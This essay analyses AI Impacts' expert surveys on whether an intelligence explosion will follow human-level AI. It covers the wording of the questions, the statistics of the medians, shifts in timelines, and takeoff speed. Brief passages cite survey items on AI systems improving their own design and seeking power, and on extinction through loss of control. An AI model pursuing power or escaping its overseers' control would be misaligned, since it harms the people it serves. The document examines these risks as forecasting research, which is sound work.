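Respondents judged whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, rather than making a forecast as they did for the superiority and speed-up questions. In every published edition of the survey, about half gave the argument a roughly even chance or better, but more respondents considered it unlikely than likely.

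The text begins "Some people have argued the following", without naming anyone. Respondents read that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. They then read that this feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. AI Impacts has used the same wording since 2016.

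### What the argument assumes

I. J. Good's version of the argument relied on a machine better than any person at all intellectual work. The version here only requires AI to do nearly all research and development, and many copies of a system no better than a good scientist would be enough for that.

The conclusion depends on how much of the work "nearly all" means. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work behind each advance, and the number of human researchers stays the same. Even if they all concentrate on that tenth and AI does the rest instantly, progress can be at most ten times as fast, and the argument depends on a speedup of more than ten times. If people have to do only a fiftieth of the work, the limit is fifty times.

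The next step in the argument is that improvements in AI speed up progress. This looks almost certain, because when AI does the research, improving it makes the research more productive. But some improvements don't help with research. For example, a model that writes funnier stories may be no better at designing chips. Research could also become harder as quickly as AI improves. If the productivity of AI systems doubled every year, but so did the work needed for each advance, advances would keep arriving at the same rate.

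A feedback loop can also exist but be too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. Suppose one round of improvements makes AI research 40% faster. The faster research leads to a second round, but the easiest improvements are gone, so it adds only 20 percentage points. If the third round adds 10 and the gains keep halving, progress levels off at 1.8 times its original pace. If each round instead adds 50% more than the one before (40 points, then 60, then 90), progress is more than ten times as fast as it was originally after the seventh round. To fit seven rounds into five years, each would have to take about eight and a half months on average.

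The five-year limit is demanding because the pace of progress would have to double about every eighteen months to become ten times as fast in that time. If it doubled every three years, progress would be about three times as fast after five years and ten times as fast after ten. Someone who expected this slower acceleration would agree that AI speeds up its own development, but would have to decide whether the argument is still "broadly" correct if its timing is wrong.

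It's also unclear when the five years begin. AI will probably take over research gradually, and much of the speed-up might happen while people still do a good part of the work. A respondent who starts the clock only once AI does nearly all research would not count that earlier speed-up.

Finally, the argument's conclusion is about technology as a whole, although the feedback loop it describes is in AI development. A researcher might expect AI systems to make AI a hundred times better within two years, but also expect trials and construction to slow most other technologies. This researcher expects an intelligence explosion in the usual sense, but could reasonably reject the argument as worded.

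### The answers

Respondents chose one of five answers, each with a range of about 20 percentage points.

| Answer | 2016 (232 answers) | 2022 (386) | 2023 (299) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

The 2016 column comes from AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey. In the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues give 21% for "about even chance" and 26% for "quite unlikely", each of which differs by one point from the figure in the column.

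The median answer was narrowly "about even chance" in all three editions. In 2023, 47% of the 299 people who answered chose one of the two lower options. In a sample of that size, that share could easily have been 52% by chance, which would have made the median "unlikely".

The results look quite different depending on how the middle band is counted. AI Impacts counts it with the higher answers and reports that 54% of respondents in 2022 put the chance above 40%, compared with 51% in 2016. One could equally count it with the lower answers and report that 71% of respondents in 2023 put the chance at 60% or less. Outside the middle band, 29% considered the argument likely in 2023 and 47% unlikely. The blog Slate Star Codex split the band in half and estimated that about 40% of AI researchers in 2016 thought the hypothesis more likely than not. The same method gives 41% for 2023.

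The lowest band includes both people who think the argument is worthless and people who give it a one-in-five chance. The exact average is therefore unknown, but in 2023 it must have been between about 34% (if every answer was at the bottom of its band) and about 54% (if every answer was at the top).

The answer "quite likely" may have confused some people, because it is the highest on this scale but in British English often means only "fairly likely", which is weaker than "likely". The percentages make the order clear to anyone who reads them. The questionnaire listed them correctly, but a chart in the 2025 journal article by Grace and colleagues reverses them, with "quite likely" next to 0–20%. This may confuse readers of the article.

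### Three meanings of "broadly correct"

Respondents could understand "broadly correct" in at least three ways. They might judge only whether the reasoning is sound. The argument concludes that the loop "could" make progress more than ten times as fast, so they would need to believe only that this is a real possibility. Or they might estimate the chance of such a speedup if AI did nearly all research and development. Or they might estimate the chance that the speedup will ever happen, which also depends on whether AI will ever do that much of the work.

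Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that the reasoning is sound. They see a 50% chance that AI will ever do nearly all research and development and, if it does, a 30% chance that progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. With these same beliefs, they could answer 90% ("quite likely"), 30% ("unlikely") or 50% × 30% = 15% ("quite unlikely"), depending on what they take the question to mean.

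Some of the spread in the answers may come from this ambiguity rather than from disagreement about AI. The 29% who considered the argument likely in 2023 don't necessarily expect an intelligence explosion, and the 47% who considered it unlikely haven't necessarily found a flaw in the reasoning.

Grace and colleagues describe the result in a table as the probability that the argument is broadly correct, but in a chart caption as the probability that progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years of HLMI. The caption presents what "could" happen as a forecast and replaces the argument's condition with HLMI, which is more demanding. Summing up all three questions, Grace and colleagues write that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility "substantial credence".

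There is weak evidence that most people were not estimating the chance of an explosion in the coming decades. In 2016, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that machines would be able to do an AI researcher's job within fifty years, and the median answer was 10%. Anyone who agreed with that and considered only the next fifty years would have had to call an explosion "quite unlikely", however convincing they found the feedback loop. Only about a quarter of those who answered the argument question that year chose "quite unlikely". The evidence is weak because answers about the job depended heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked other respondents how many years it would be until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do it, the median answer was fifty.

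### An argument without a counterargument

Respondents saw an argument for an intelligence explosion but none against it. AI Impacts could have included counterarguments, such as that new ideas become harder to find or that some experiments take years no matter who designs them. Reading only one side may make respondents more likely to accept the argument, because recalling a reason they have just read is easier than thinking of an objection. It may instead make them less likely to accept it, because researchers who review papers are used to looking for flaws, and the phrase "Some people have argued" could make them more skeptical.

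Everyone read the same text, so the answers can't show which effect was larger. AI Impacts could find out by adding a counterargument to the text for a random half of respondents. With about 300 answers in total, this test would detect only a fairly large effect, because a gap of less than eleven percentage points between the halves could be due to chance.

AI Impacts also showed some respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, again without a counterargument. Russell warns that a highly capable AI system may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 86% of those who answered said that this argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem. The two questions are too different to compare exactly, but a general tendency to agree with whatever they read can't explain why so many respondents took Russell's argument seriously and so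 many doubted the one for an intelligence explosion.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The article gives as examples the questions about human extinction and those that tell respondents to assume HLMI.

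The second example applies to the superiority and speed-up questions. Neither example applies to the argument question, which doesn't mention extinction or require respondents to assume HLMI. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze risk carefully, and points out that they don't have to justify their predictions. This also applies to the argument question, where respondents could reject the argument without naming the step they thought was wrong.

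Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. Scientific American reports his objection that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The question about the intelligence explosion argument is less open to this criticism because it describes a mechanism.

People who decline the survey because they dislike the questions could also affect the results. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined explain why. Only twelve replied, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace writes that people who decline because of their opinions could make up about 10% of non-respondents, but considers this unlikely.

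Suppose the figure were 10% in 2023 and all of these people would have called the argument "quite unlikely". The share of researchers who gave it an even chance or better would fall from 53% to between 48% and 49%, and the median answer would become "unlikely". This is an extreme assumption, since people can dislike the survey for many reasons, but it shows that a small group could change the median.

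In the October 2025 *FAQ* from AI Impacts, Grace defends the survey's methods. The team tested questions by having people take the survey while explaining aloud how they interpreted the questions and reached their answers. For several topics, the team also asks similar questions in different ways to see whether the wording affects the answers.

These are good practices, but they don't answer the objection that the argument question is one-sided. Talking aloud can reveal that a text is confusing, but not how people would have answered if they had also read a counterargument. The team has also used only one version of the argument question, though it has several versions of its questions about extinction and the date of HLMI. The superiority and speed-up questions are about related events, but they can't serve as alternative wordings because they don't present an argument. Grace acknowledges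 in the same *FAQ* that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when the wording changes, so the answers to the argument question might have been quite different with another text.

### AI systems that improve their own design

The 2023 survey included another question related to self-improvement, this time without an accompanying argument. Respondents estimated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Between 649 and 667 people answered for each trait.

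One of the traits was that the systems make design improvements to increase their own performance. *Thousand Authors*, a set of Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology slides about the survey, lists it among the three traits that respondents least expected. Even so, its median answer was "even chance" or higher, as Grace and colleagues report for every trait except taking actions to attain power.

In some ways this trait requires much less than the argument for an intelligence explosion. A system that rewrote part of its own code and ran 2% faster would qualify, even if people did all other AI research and no further improvements followed. But the trait had a deadline of 2043, only twenty years away, whereas the argument has no date. A researcher could doubt that any AI system would improve its own design by then and still find the argument convincing. Another could expect such systems well before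 2043 but reject the argument because they think each round of improvements would add less than the one before.

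## How the answers compare across 2016, 2022 and 2023

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and their forecast for FAOL moved from 2164 to 2116. Their median answers about what would follow HLMI didn't change.

Only one of the five medians from the superiority, speed-up and argument questions has changed since 2016. The median chance that machines will be vastly better than humans within thirty years of HLMI rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The stability of these medians is weaker evidence of settled opinion than it looks, mainly because people tend to answer in round numbers.

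### How far the expected dates moved

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

These dates come from a table by Grace and colleagues, whose text gives 2136 instead of 2138 for the 2016 FAOL forecast. The 50% date for HLMI changed by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Nearly all of the move to an earlier date came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 10% dates, however, were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016.

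Chance is a poor explanation for the changes in the HLMI and FAOL answers between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues tested this using only the respondents who had said how many years it would take to reach a 50% probability. They compared the two years' averages after dropping the most extreme answers at each end. HLMI moved about 12 years closer (95% interval roughly 8 to 17 years), and FAOL moved about 38 years closer (13 to 62 years).

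The same test shows that respondents' forecast for when machines could do an AI researcher's job moved about 22 years earlier, with an interval of 9 to 35 years. This forecast is the closest to the condition in the argument for an intelligence explosion, but the median answer about that argument stayed the same.

The answers about what follows HLMI stayed constant, but the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. If those answers apply whenever HLMI arrives, anyone planning for the period after it would have that much less time to prepare.

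### Combined dates and medians respond differently

The dates and the medians are different kinds of statistic. Grace and colleagues calculate each date by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaging all the curves, so every answer affects the date, including the most extreme ones. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both steps require judgment calls. Minor changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's date for HLMI from 2059, as AI Impacts first reported it, to 2060.

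A median depends only on the answers in the middle. If everyone who gave vast superiority a chance above 10% raised their answer, the average would rise but the median would stay at 10%. Some of the contrast between the changing dates and the constant medians could therefore come from the choice of statistic. That choice can't explain all of the change in the dates, because the averages without extreme answers also changed a lot.

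The 2023 survey also got about six times as many forecasts of when HLMI will arrive (1,714) as answers to any one of the three questions about what happens afterwards. A change in opinion of the same size would therefore be much easier to detect in the forecast dates.

### How precise a median of 281 answers is

In 2023, 281 people estimated the probability that machines would be vastly superior to humans within two years of reaching human-level intelligence, so the median is the 141st-lowest answer. It may differ by chance from the true median, which is the one we would get if every researcher in the field answered.

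If we ignore ties, a randomly chosen researcher is equally likely to answer above or below the true median, so the number of respondents below it behaves like the number of heads in 281 coin tosses. That number averages 140.5, with a standard deviation of √281 ÷ 2, or about 8.4. It falls within 1.96 × 8.4 = 16.4 of the average, or between about 124 and 157, 95% of the time. Dividing by 281 gives 44% and 56%, so the 95% interval for the median runs from about the 44th to the 56th percentile of the answers.

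Grace and colleagues don't report the answers at those percentiles, so we can't express this interval as probabilities. If the 44th percentile was 8% and the 56th was 15%, the true median could easily be anywhere between them. But if everyone from the 44th to the 56th percentile answered 10%, the interval would have no width and the median would look perfectly precise. Another sample would almost certainly produce 10% again, even if opinion had shifted somewhat.

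### Round numbers can hide changes or exaggerate them

Many respondents in 2016 seem to have answered in round numbers. The quartiles and medians that Grace and colleagues report are 1%, 10% and 25% for the two-year superiority question, and 5%, 20% and 50% for the two-year speed-up question. If respondents had used the whole scale, we would expect at least one value like 7% or 23%.

Suppose 45 out of 100 researchers answer 5% or less, 25 answer 10%, and 30 answer 20% or more. The 50th and 51st-lowest answers are both 10%, so the median is 10%. If 19 of the 25 people who answered 10% raise their answers to 20%, the median is still 10%. If one more does so, the median becomes 15%. If instead just six of those 25 lower their answers to 5%, the median falls to 5%. The number of people who must change their answers to move the median depends on where the middle of the group falls within the cluster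 at 10%.

Something similar happened with another question, included in every edition of the survey, about how good or bad the long-run impact of HLMI would be for humanity. AI Impacts has published both the mean and median answers.

| Probability given to each outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Extremely good, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
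| Extremely good, mean | 27% | 24% | 23% |

The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys. The mean rose by about half in 2022 and fell back in 2023. The share of respondents who gave this outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If slightly more respondents had done so in 2022, the median that year would have doubled to 10%.

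The answers for an extremely good outcome show the reverse, with the median halving between 2016 and 2022 while the mean fell by only three points. The medians alone suggest that researchers became far less hopeful but did not change their minds about the danger, whereas the means suggest that they became slightly less hopeful and, in 2022, considerably more worried.

The medians about what follows HLMI could mislead in both of these ways. The papers on the survey don't give the means that would reveal this, but AI Impacts has released the anonymized 2022 and 2023 answers, so anyone could calculate them.

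### Whether the rise from 50% to 60% is real

The one median that changed may have done so by chance. At least half of the 214 answers in 2016 were 50% or less, and at least half of the 371 answers in 2022 were 60% or more. The share of answers above 50% could have risen by twenty percentage points or by a fraction of a point to produce this change.

That share would have to rise by about 8.4 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25/214 + 0.25/371)) for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. The published figures don't show whether it rose that much.

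Suppose opinion never changed, and exactly half of all researchers would answer 50% or less and the other half 60% or more. Each edition's median would then be about equally likely to be 50% or 60%. All three medians would match only about a quarter of the time, so a sequence like 50%, 60%, 60% would be unsurprising.

There is also some evidence that the change was real. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, chance would produce a gap of more than about eight points between the 2016 and 2022 medians only one time in twenty, and the actual gap was ten. The 2023 median was also 60%, from a mostly different group of people, so the 2022 result is less likely to have been a fluke, though the 2016 result could have been one. Given the published evidence, both a modest rise and no rise are plausible.

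### The argument question gives better evidence of stability

We can estimate the average answer to the argument question from the published shares by treating everyone as answering at about the middle of their range (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%). For 2023, this gives 0.23 × 10 + 0.24 × 30 + 0.24 × 50 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.09 × 90, or about 44%. The same calculation gives about 43% for 2016 and 45% for 2022.

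With these sample sizes, the 95% margin of error on the change in the average between 2016 and 2023 is four to five points either way. A small shift could have gone undetected, but a large one is unlikely. The average is stronger evidence than the constant median because every answer contributes to it. It is still somewhat coarse, since a researcher whose estimate rose from 45% to 55% would have chosen "about even chance" both times.

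The spread of answers may have narrowed between 2016 and 2022, even though the average didn't change. The share who chose "likely" rose by nine percentage points, while the shares at the two ends of the scale each fell by five. A chi-squared test on the rounded percentages suggests that chance would produce a difference this large about one time in forty. But three editions give three pairs to compare, so one unusual result is not very surprising, and by 2023 the answers were closer to those of 2016. The expected dates moved most between 2022 and 2023, but the change in these answers over that period is well within what chance would produce.

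### Why the medians might have stayed the same

Researchers may have a steady view of what would follow HLMI. They can expect HLMI thirteen years sooner without changing what they expect to happen afterward. ChatGPT gave them a reason to think that AI was improving faster than they had expected. It gave them much less evidence about whether slow experiments or a shortage of good ideas would limit automated research, which would matter a great deal after HLMI.

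Answers to the survey's questions about human extinction provide some support for this explanation. Grace and colleagues report that the mean probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. The mean for a similar outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI was 20.5% in 2022 and 19.4% in 2023. Means are less affected by round numbers, so researchers' views on these distant consequences seem to have stayed fairly steady while their predicted dates changed. The evidence is mixed, though, because the mean probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9% over the same fourteen months.

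The medians may also have stayed the same because many respondents have no settled view. In 2016, a third said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI would be developed, and only 8% had thought about it "a great deal". The 2023 answers were similar. These answers are about timing, and people may have thought even less about what comes afterward. Someone without a considered opinion might write 10% to mean "possible but unlikely" and 60% to mean "probably". Different respondents could choose those same numbers in each survey, which would keep the medians stable.

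Lack of thought can't be the whole explanation, because respondents had not thought much about the date of HLMI either, and those answers changed a lot. A lack of relevant news would also have to play a part. Researchers heard constantly about new AI abilities in 2023, which could change even a casual guess about dates, but they had little to prompt a new guess about the years after HLMI.

Under either explanation, coarse answers could hide a moderate change in opinion, but not easily a very large one. If most researchers had come to think that vast superiority within two years was more likely than not, the median would have risen far above 10%.

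The respondents also changed. In 2022 the survey team contacted about 4,271 people, drawn from half of the researchers who had published at the two conferences, so the group being sampled had grown about fivefold since 2016. In 2023, half of those who answered a question about their careers had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so they had started after the 2016 survey. The medians therefore can't have stayed constant mainly because the same people kept their opinions. Older researchers might have raised their estimates while newcomers gave lower ones, or the reverse, with little effect on the overall result.

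A change in where respondents came from probably doesn't explain the earlier dates. In 2023, researchers who took their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else. This group made up roughly 33% of respondents with a known region in 2016 and 39% of those who forecast HLMI in 2023. An increase of six percentage points would bring the average forecast forward by less than a year. Grace and colleagues don't give a regional breakdown for the three questions about what follows HLMI, so the published results don't allow the same calculation for those questions.

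The 2023 survey expanded from two publication venues to six, which could also affect comparisons with the earlier editions. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the four added venues. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by about three months, and their dates for FAOL differed by about six years. Both gaps are much smaller than the changes of 13 and 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

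However, the detailed comparison covers only the dates of 38 milestones (HLMI, FAOL, four occupations and 32 tasks), not the superiority, speed-up or argument questions. The 2024 preprint states more generally that respondents from different venues agreed, but only "where we checked", so it is unclear whether they agreed about an intelligence explosion.

About 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and if they disagreed with the rest on this question, the overall median could have hidden a real change. Suppose the share of them who gave vast superiority within two years a chance above 10% had risen from 45% to 55%, enough to raise their median above 10%. If only 40% of the other respondents gave an answer that high, the overall share would be 0.58 × 55% + 0.42 × 40%, or about 49%, and the overall median would still be 10%. There is no evidence that this happened, but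 the published check can't rule it out. This problem doesn't affect the stability between 2016 and 2022, because both samples came from those two conferences.

Dropout may also have affected the samples. In 2022, 27% of respondents didn't finish the survey, compared with 5% in 2023. People who abandon a long list of speculative questions might be more skeptical of an intelligence explosion than those who finish, which would make the 2022 answers somewhat too high for a fair comparison with 2023.

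Asking the same people again is the best way to tell whether answers changed because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers responded. AI Impacts set out to do this in 2022 by contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a 2019 survey by another team, and giving returning participants the questions they had answered before. The papers on the 2022 and 2023 editions don't report results from this panel. The 2019 survey can't serve by itself as a data point between the 2016 and 2022 editions, because that team reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI.

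The latest published answers to all three questions date from October 2023. Some forecasters outside the series have changed their expectations considerably since then, and the ESPAI medians may have moved too.

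## What the answers imply about the speed of takeoff

ESPAI respondents gave probabilities for two dates, 2 and 30 years after HLMI, but never estimated how long takeoff would last. Any more exact statement about its speed depends on assumptions about the years in between.

### Bostrom's fast, moderate and slow takeoffs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long machines take to get from human level to radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of this part of the book for an online reading group, Katja Grace notes that the length of takeoff affects which responses are feasible. A government could pass laws and negotiate treaties over several years, but in three days it could do little more than order a company to turn off its computers.

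The surveys' two-year mark falls within Bostrom's moderate category, and the thirty-year mark falls at the short end of his slow one. The two-year answers cover all fast takeoffs and many moderate ones. A researcher who sees a 10% chance that machines far surpass humans within days of HLMI would answer 10%, and so would one who sees a 10% chance that this takes twenty months. A respondent's probability of a fast takeoff could therefore be anywhere from zero to their two-year answer.

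Similarly, the thirty-year answers don't distinguish moderate takeoffs from slow ones. Someone who answers 10% for two years and 60% for thirty gives a 50% chance to a takeoff that lasts between two and thirty years. That could mean three years, which Bostrom would call moderate, or twenty-five, which he would call slow. The remaining 40% covers longer takeoffs and futures in which machines never become vastly better than people.

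Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't rule out a slow one. He treats the speed of improvement as the effort that goes into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. He expects effort to rise after AI reaches human level, first because investors take more interest and then because AI does more of the work itself, and he expects the difficulty to stay level or fall. This is the best-known argument for a quick takeoff. Grace, the survey's lead researcher, broke it into ten steps and wrote that she didn't think it held.

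Bostrom's endpoint is also more advanced than ESPAI's. In his model, a single AI system passes the combined ability of human civilization before it reaches what he calls strong superintelligence. A machine could be vastly better than any individual at every profession well before that.

### Yearly chances from the 2023 medians

The simplest way to fill in the missing years is to assume that the change, if it hasn't happened yet, has one constant yearly chance of happening up to year 2 and another from year 2 to year 30.

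The median answers give vast superiority a 10% chance of happening within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within 30 years. If the yearly chance is a constant *p* for the first two years, then (1 − *p*)² = 0.9, so *p* is about 5%. If it is a constant *q* for the next 28 years, then 0.9 × (1 − *q*)²⁸ = 0.4, so *q* is about 3%. At that rate, the cumulative chance reaches 50% about 22 years after HLMI.

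The same method puts the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology at about 11% a year at first and 5% a year afterward, so the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 11 or 12 years.

| Years after HLMI | Chance of vast superiority | Chance of a dramatic speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11% |
| 2 (survey median) | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 17% | 31% |
| 10 | 29% | 46% |
| 20 | 47% | 67% |
| 30 (survey median) | 60% | 80% |

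Respondents gave figures only for years 2 and 30. If the total chance instead rose by the same number of percentage points each year after year 2, the chance of vast superiority would reach 50% after about 24 years, and the chance of the speed-up after 16. A Weibull curve, in which the yearly chance falls smoothly from the start, gives about 21 years for superiority and 9 or 10 for the speed-up. The date for superiority therefore depends less on the method than the date for the speed-up does, but a curve with a sudden jump could put either date almost anywhere between years 2 and 30.

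The assumption of a constant rate is least useful for the first days after HLMI, because it rules out a cluster of very fast takeoffs. Under that assumption, a 5% yearly chance of vast superiority means about a 0.04% chance within three days, but this figure is not evidence that researchers consider a takeoff of days almost impossible.

The median answers imply that the yearly chances of vast superiority and of the speed-up are both higher in the first two years than later. If the yearly chance of vast superiority were constant over the thirty years, a 60% chance by year 30 would imply about 6% by year 2, but the median answer was 10%. For the speed-up, 80% by year 30 would imply about 10% by year 2, but the median answer was 20%. Rounding could explain the difference for superiority, because someone who thinks 6% or 7% may write 10%. It is a weaker explanation for the speed-up, since people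 who thought 10% could have written it.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that the median answer about human extinction would be around 8% without rounding, rather than 5% or 10%. If the unrounded median for machines becoming vastly superior to humans within two years of human-level machine intelligence were also 8%, the chance per year would be about 4%. A median of 15% would imply about 8% per year.

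The two medians may also not match any one researcher's answers. Suppose three researchers answer the superiority question. The first gives 5% within two years and 90% within thirty, the second gives 10% and 30%, and the third gives 50% and 60%. The medians are 10% and 60%, as in the survey, but nobody gave that pair of answers. A curve through the medians would give a 50% chance that the change comes between years 2 and 30, while the three researchers' own answers give 85%, 20% and 10%.

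Respondents' answers varied widely, which a single curve doesn't show. In 2016, a quarter of respondents put the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching human level at 1% or less, which is a yearly chance of at most 0.5%. Another quarter put it at 25% or more, which is at least 13% a year.

### Why a tenfold speed-up looks likelier than vast superiority

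The median chance was higher for the speed-up than for vast superiority at both dates. Many copies of a machine only slightly better than a scientist could speed up technology, even if slow progress in a single profession delayed vast superiority.

A respondent whose answers matched both medians would give a 20% chance to a speed-up within two years, but only a 10% chance to machines becoming vastly better than people at everything in that time. They would therefore have to give at least a 10% chance to a speed-up within two years without vastly superior machines.

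The speed-up and vastly superior machines probably both come early in some futures and late, or never, in others. A person can believe this and still give the speed-up better odds at every date. It would be a mistake to read the two even-odds dates as a sequence in which technology speeds up in year 11 or 12 and machines become vastly superior in year 22. At ten times the old pace, the years in between would bring more than a century's worth of progress, and it is hard to see why machines would still be only modestly better than people at some jobs.

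Mowshowitz thinks both sets of answers are much too low. In his view, a machine that can do everything better than a person, and is built so differently from one, would already be vastly better than people on the day HLMI arrives. He writes that a 10% chance of this two years later "simply makes zero sense". He also considers it obvious that HLMI would make technological progress ten times as fast, unless people mostly chose not to use it.

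Mowshowitz is probably right about most tasks, because machines will have passed people at those long before HLMI. But HLMI arrives when machines pass people at the last task, possibly by a small margin, and a narrow lead on one task can limit performance in a whole profession. Suppose a surgical robot plans operations instantly but is only slightly quicker than a person at cutting and stitching. If those take up half of a two-hour operation, the robot would finish in a little under an hour, which is faster but not vastly so. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger for the speed-up, since machines that can do every research task could be copied in large numbers. Laboratories would still have to adopt them, though, and the definition of HLMI requires only that such machines be feasible.

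### Whether an even chance of an explosion fits the other answers

The median respondent gave "about even" odds to the argument that a feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. But on the curve above, the chance of a dramatic speed-up within five years of HLMI is only 31%. Whether these figures conflict depends on what people meant by their answers.

If they meant it as a forecast and started the five years at HLMI, as one of the chart captions by Grace and colleagues implies, the chance of a speed-up by year 5 should be at least 41%, the bottom of the "about even" range. This is fairly easy to reconcile with the medians. If the initial 11% yearly chance lasted five years instead of two, the total would reach 43%, and about 4% a year after that would bring it to 80% by year 30. To reach 50% by year 5, the yearly chance would have to rise from 11% to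 about 15% between years 2 and 5. Someone could expect this increase if they thought two years was too short to build the necessary data centers but five years was enough.

The loop could also start well after HLMI. If companies took twelve years to hand most research over to machines and progress then became ten times as fast within three years, the explosion would take less than five years but would count only in the thirty-year answer. A respondent could see a 20% chance of an explosion in the first two years, a 30% chance of a later one, and a 30% chance that progress becomes ten times as fast more gradually. This person would put the chance of an explosion at 50% and answer the speed-up question with 20% for two years and 80% for thirty.

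The word "could" offers another way to reconcile the answers. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that the reasoning is sound and, if it is, a 40% chance that the loop has its full effect within two years of HLMI. They would answer "about even" to the argument question. If they saw no other route to an early speed-up, they would answer 20% (50% × 40%) to the speed-up question.

An intelligence explosion before HLMI is harder to fit with the medians. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes how automated AI research could compress years of AI progress into months, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Suppose a respondent sees a 50% chance that, by the time HLMI arrives, automated AI research has already made technology advance ten times as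 fast as it does today. If they compare the pace after HLMI with today's, they should answer at least 50% for two years, well above the median of 20%. If they compare it with the pace at HLMI, reaching the median of 80% by year 30 would require a second large acceleration in many of the futures that had already had one. Two years at ten times today's pace would also bring twenty years' worth of progress, so they should probably give vast superiority within two years more than the median 10% chance.

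The answers are least consistent if "about even" means a 50% chance that machines become vastly better than humans at all professions within five years of HLMI. To match the superiority medians, the yearly chance would have to be 5% for two years, jump to 18% for the next three, and then drop below 1% for the following twenty-five. A few researchers may believe something like this, but it would be a strange view for the typical respondent.

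The answer format may also explain part of the gap. People typed a percentage for the speed-up question but chose from five options for the argument question. Unlike a blank box, the five options have an obvious middle, "about even chance". Someone with no firm opinion might choose it, which would pull that question's median toward 50%.

The published medians don't show which of these explanations applies. The one based on "could" needs the fewest extra assumptions, since it follows the argument's wording and doesn't depend on when the loop starts.

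### A gradual takeoff or a serious warning

Grace and her co-authors have summarized these results in different ways. In the 2017 paper, they called explosive progress after HLMI "possible but improbable". In the January 2024 preprint, they concluded that the typical respondent took an intelligence explosion seriously but on balance didn't think it would bring "something like a rapid acceleration of progress". They dropped that phrase from the 2025 journal version. The change is an improvement, because the median respondent gave an 80% chance of dramatically faster progress within thirty years.

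The summary of AI Impacts' 2022 survey emphasizes the thirty-year answers instead. It reports that the median respondent thinks machines will "probably" be vastly better than humans within thirty years of HLMI and that technological progress will "probably" accelerate dramatically. The 2016 and 2022 medians are nearly the same, so the difference between "improbable" and "probably" comes mostly from which of the two dates is emphasized.

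The two-year answers favor a gradual takeoff. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly superior to humans within two years of HLMI and a 20% chance that technological progress would have sped up dramatically by then. They gave a 40% chance that vast superiority would take more than thirty years or never come. If we draw the line between moderate and slow takeoffs at ten years, the curve gives about a 29% chance of a fast or moderate takeoff, which Bostrom considers likely. This gap exists even though ESPAI's HLMI is a demanding starting point and its endpoint is less extreme than Bostrom's, both of which should make takeoff look shorter.

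But a long wait for vast superiority doesn't have to mean gradual progress. One researcher might expect machines to improve a little every year after HLMI and pass the "vastly better" threshold in about 22 years, give or take a decade or more. Another might expect progress to stall at HLMI until somebody has a crucial insight, with a small chance of that each year, and machines to become vastly better within a week of it. These two could give the same answers to the superiority question. Bostrom's categories don't separate them either, because he counts from human level and would call a leap in year 22 the end of a slow takeoff. Yet only the first future would give people living at the time years of visible warning.

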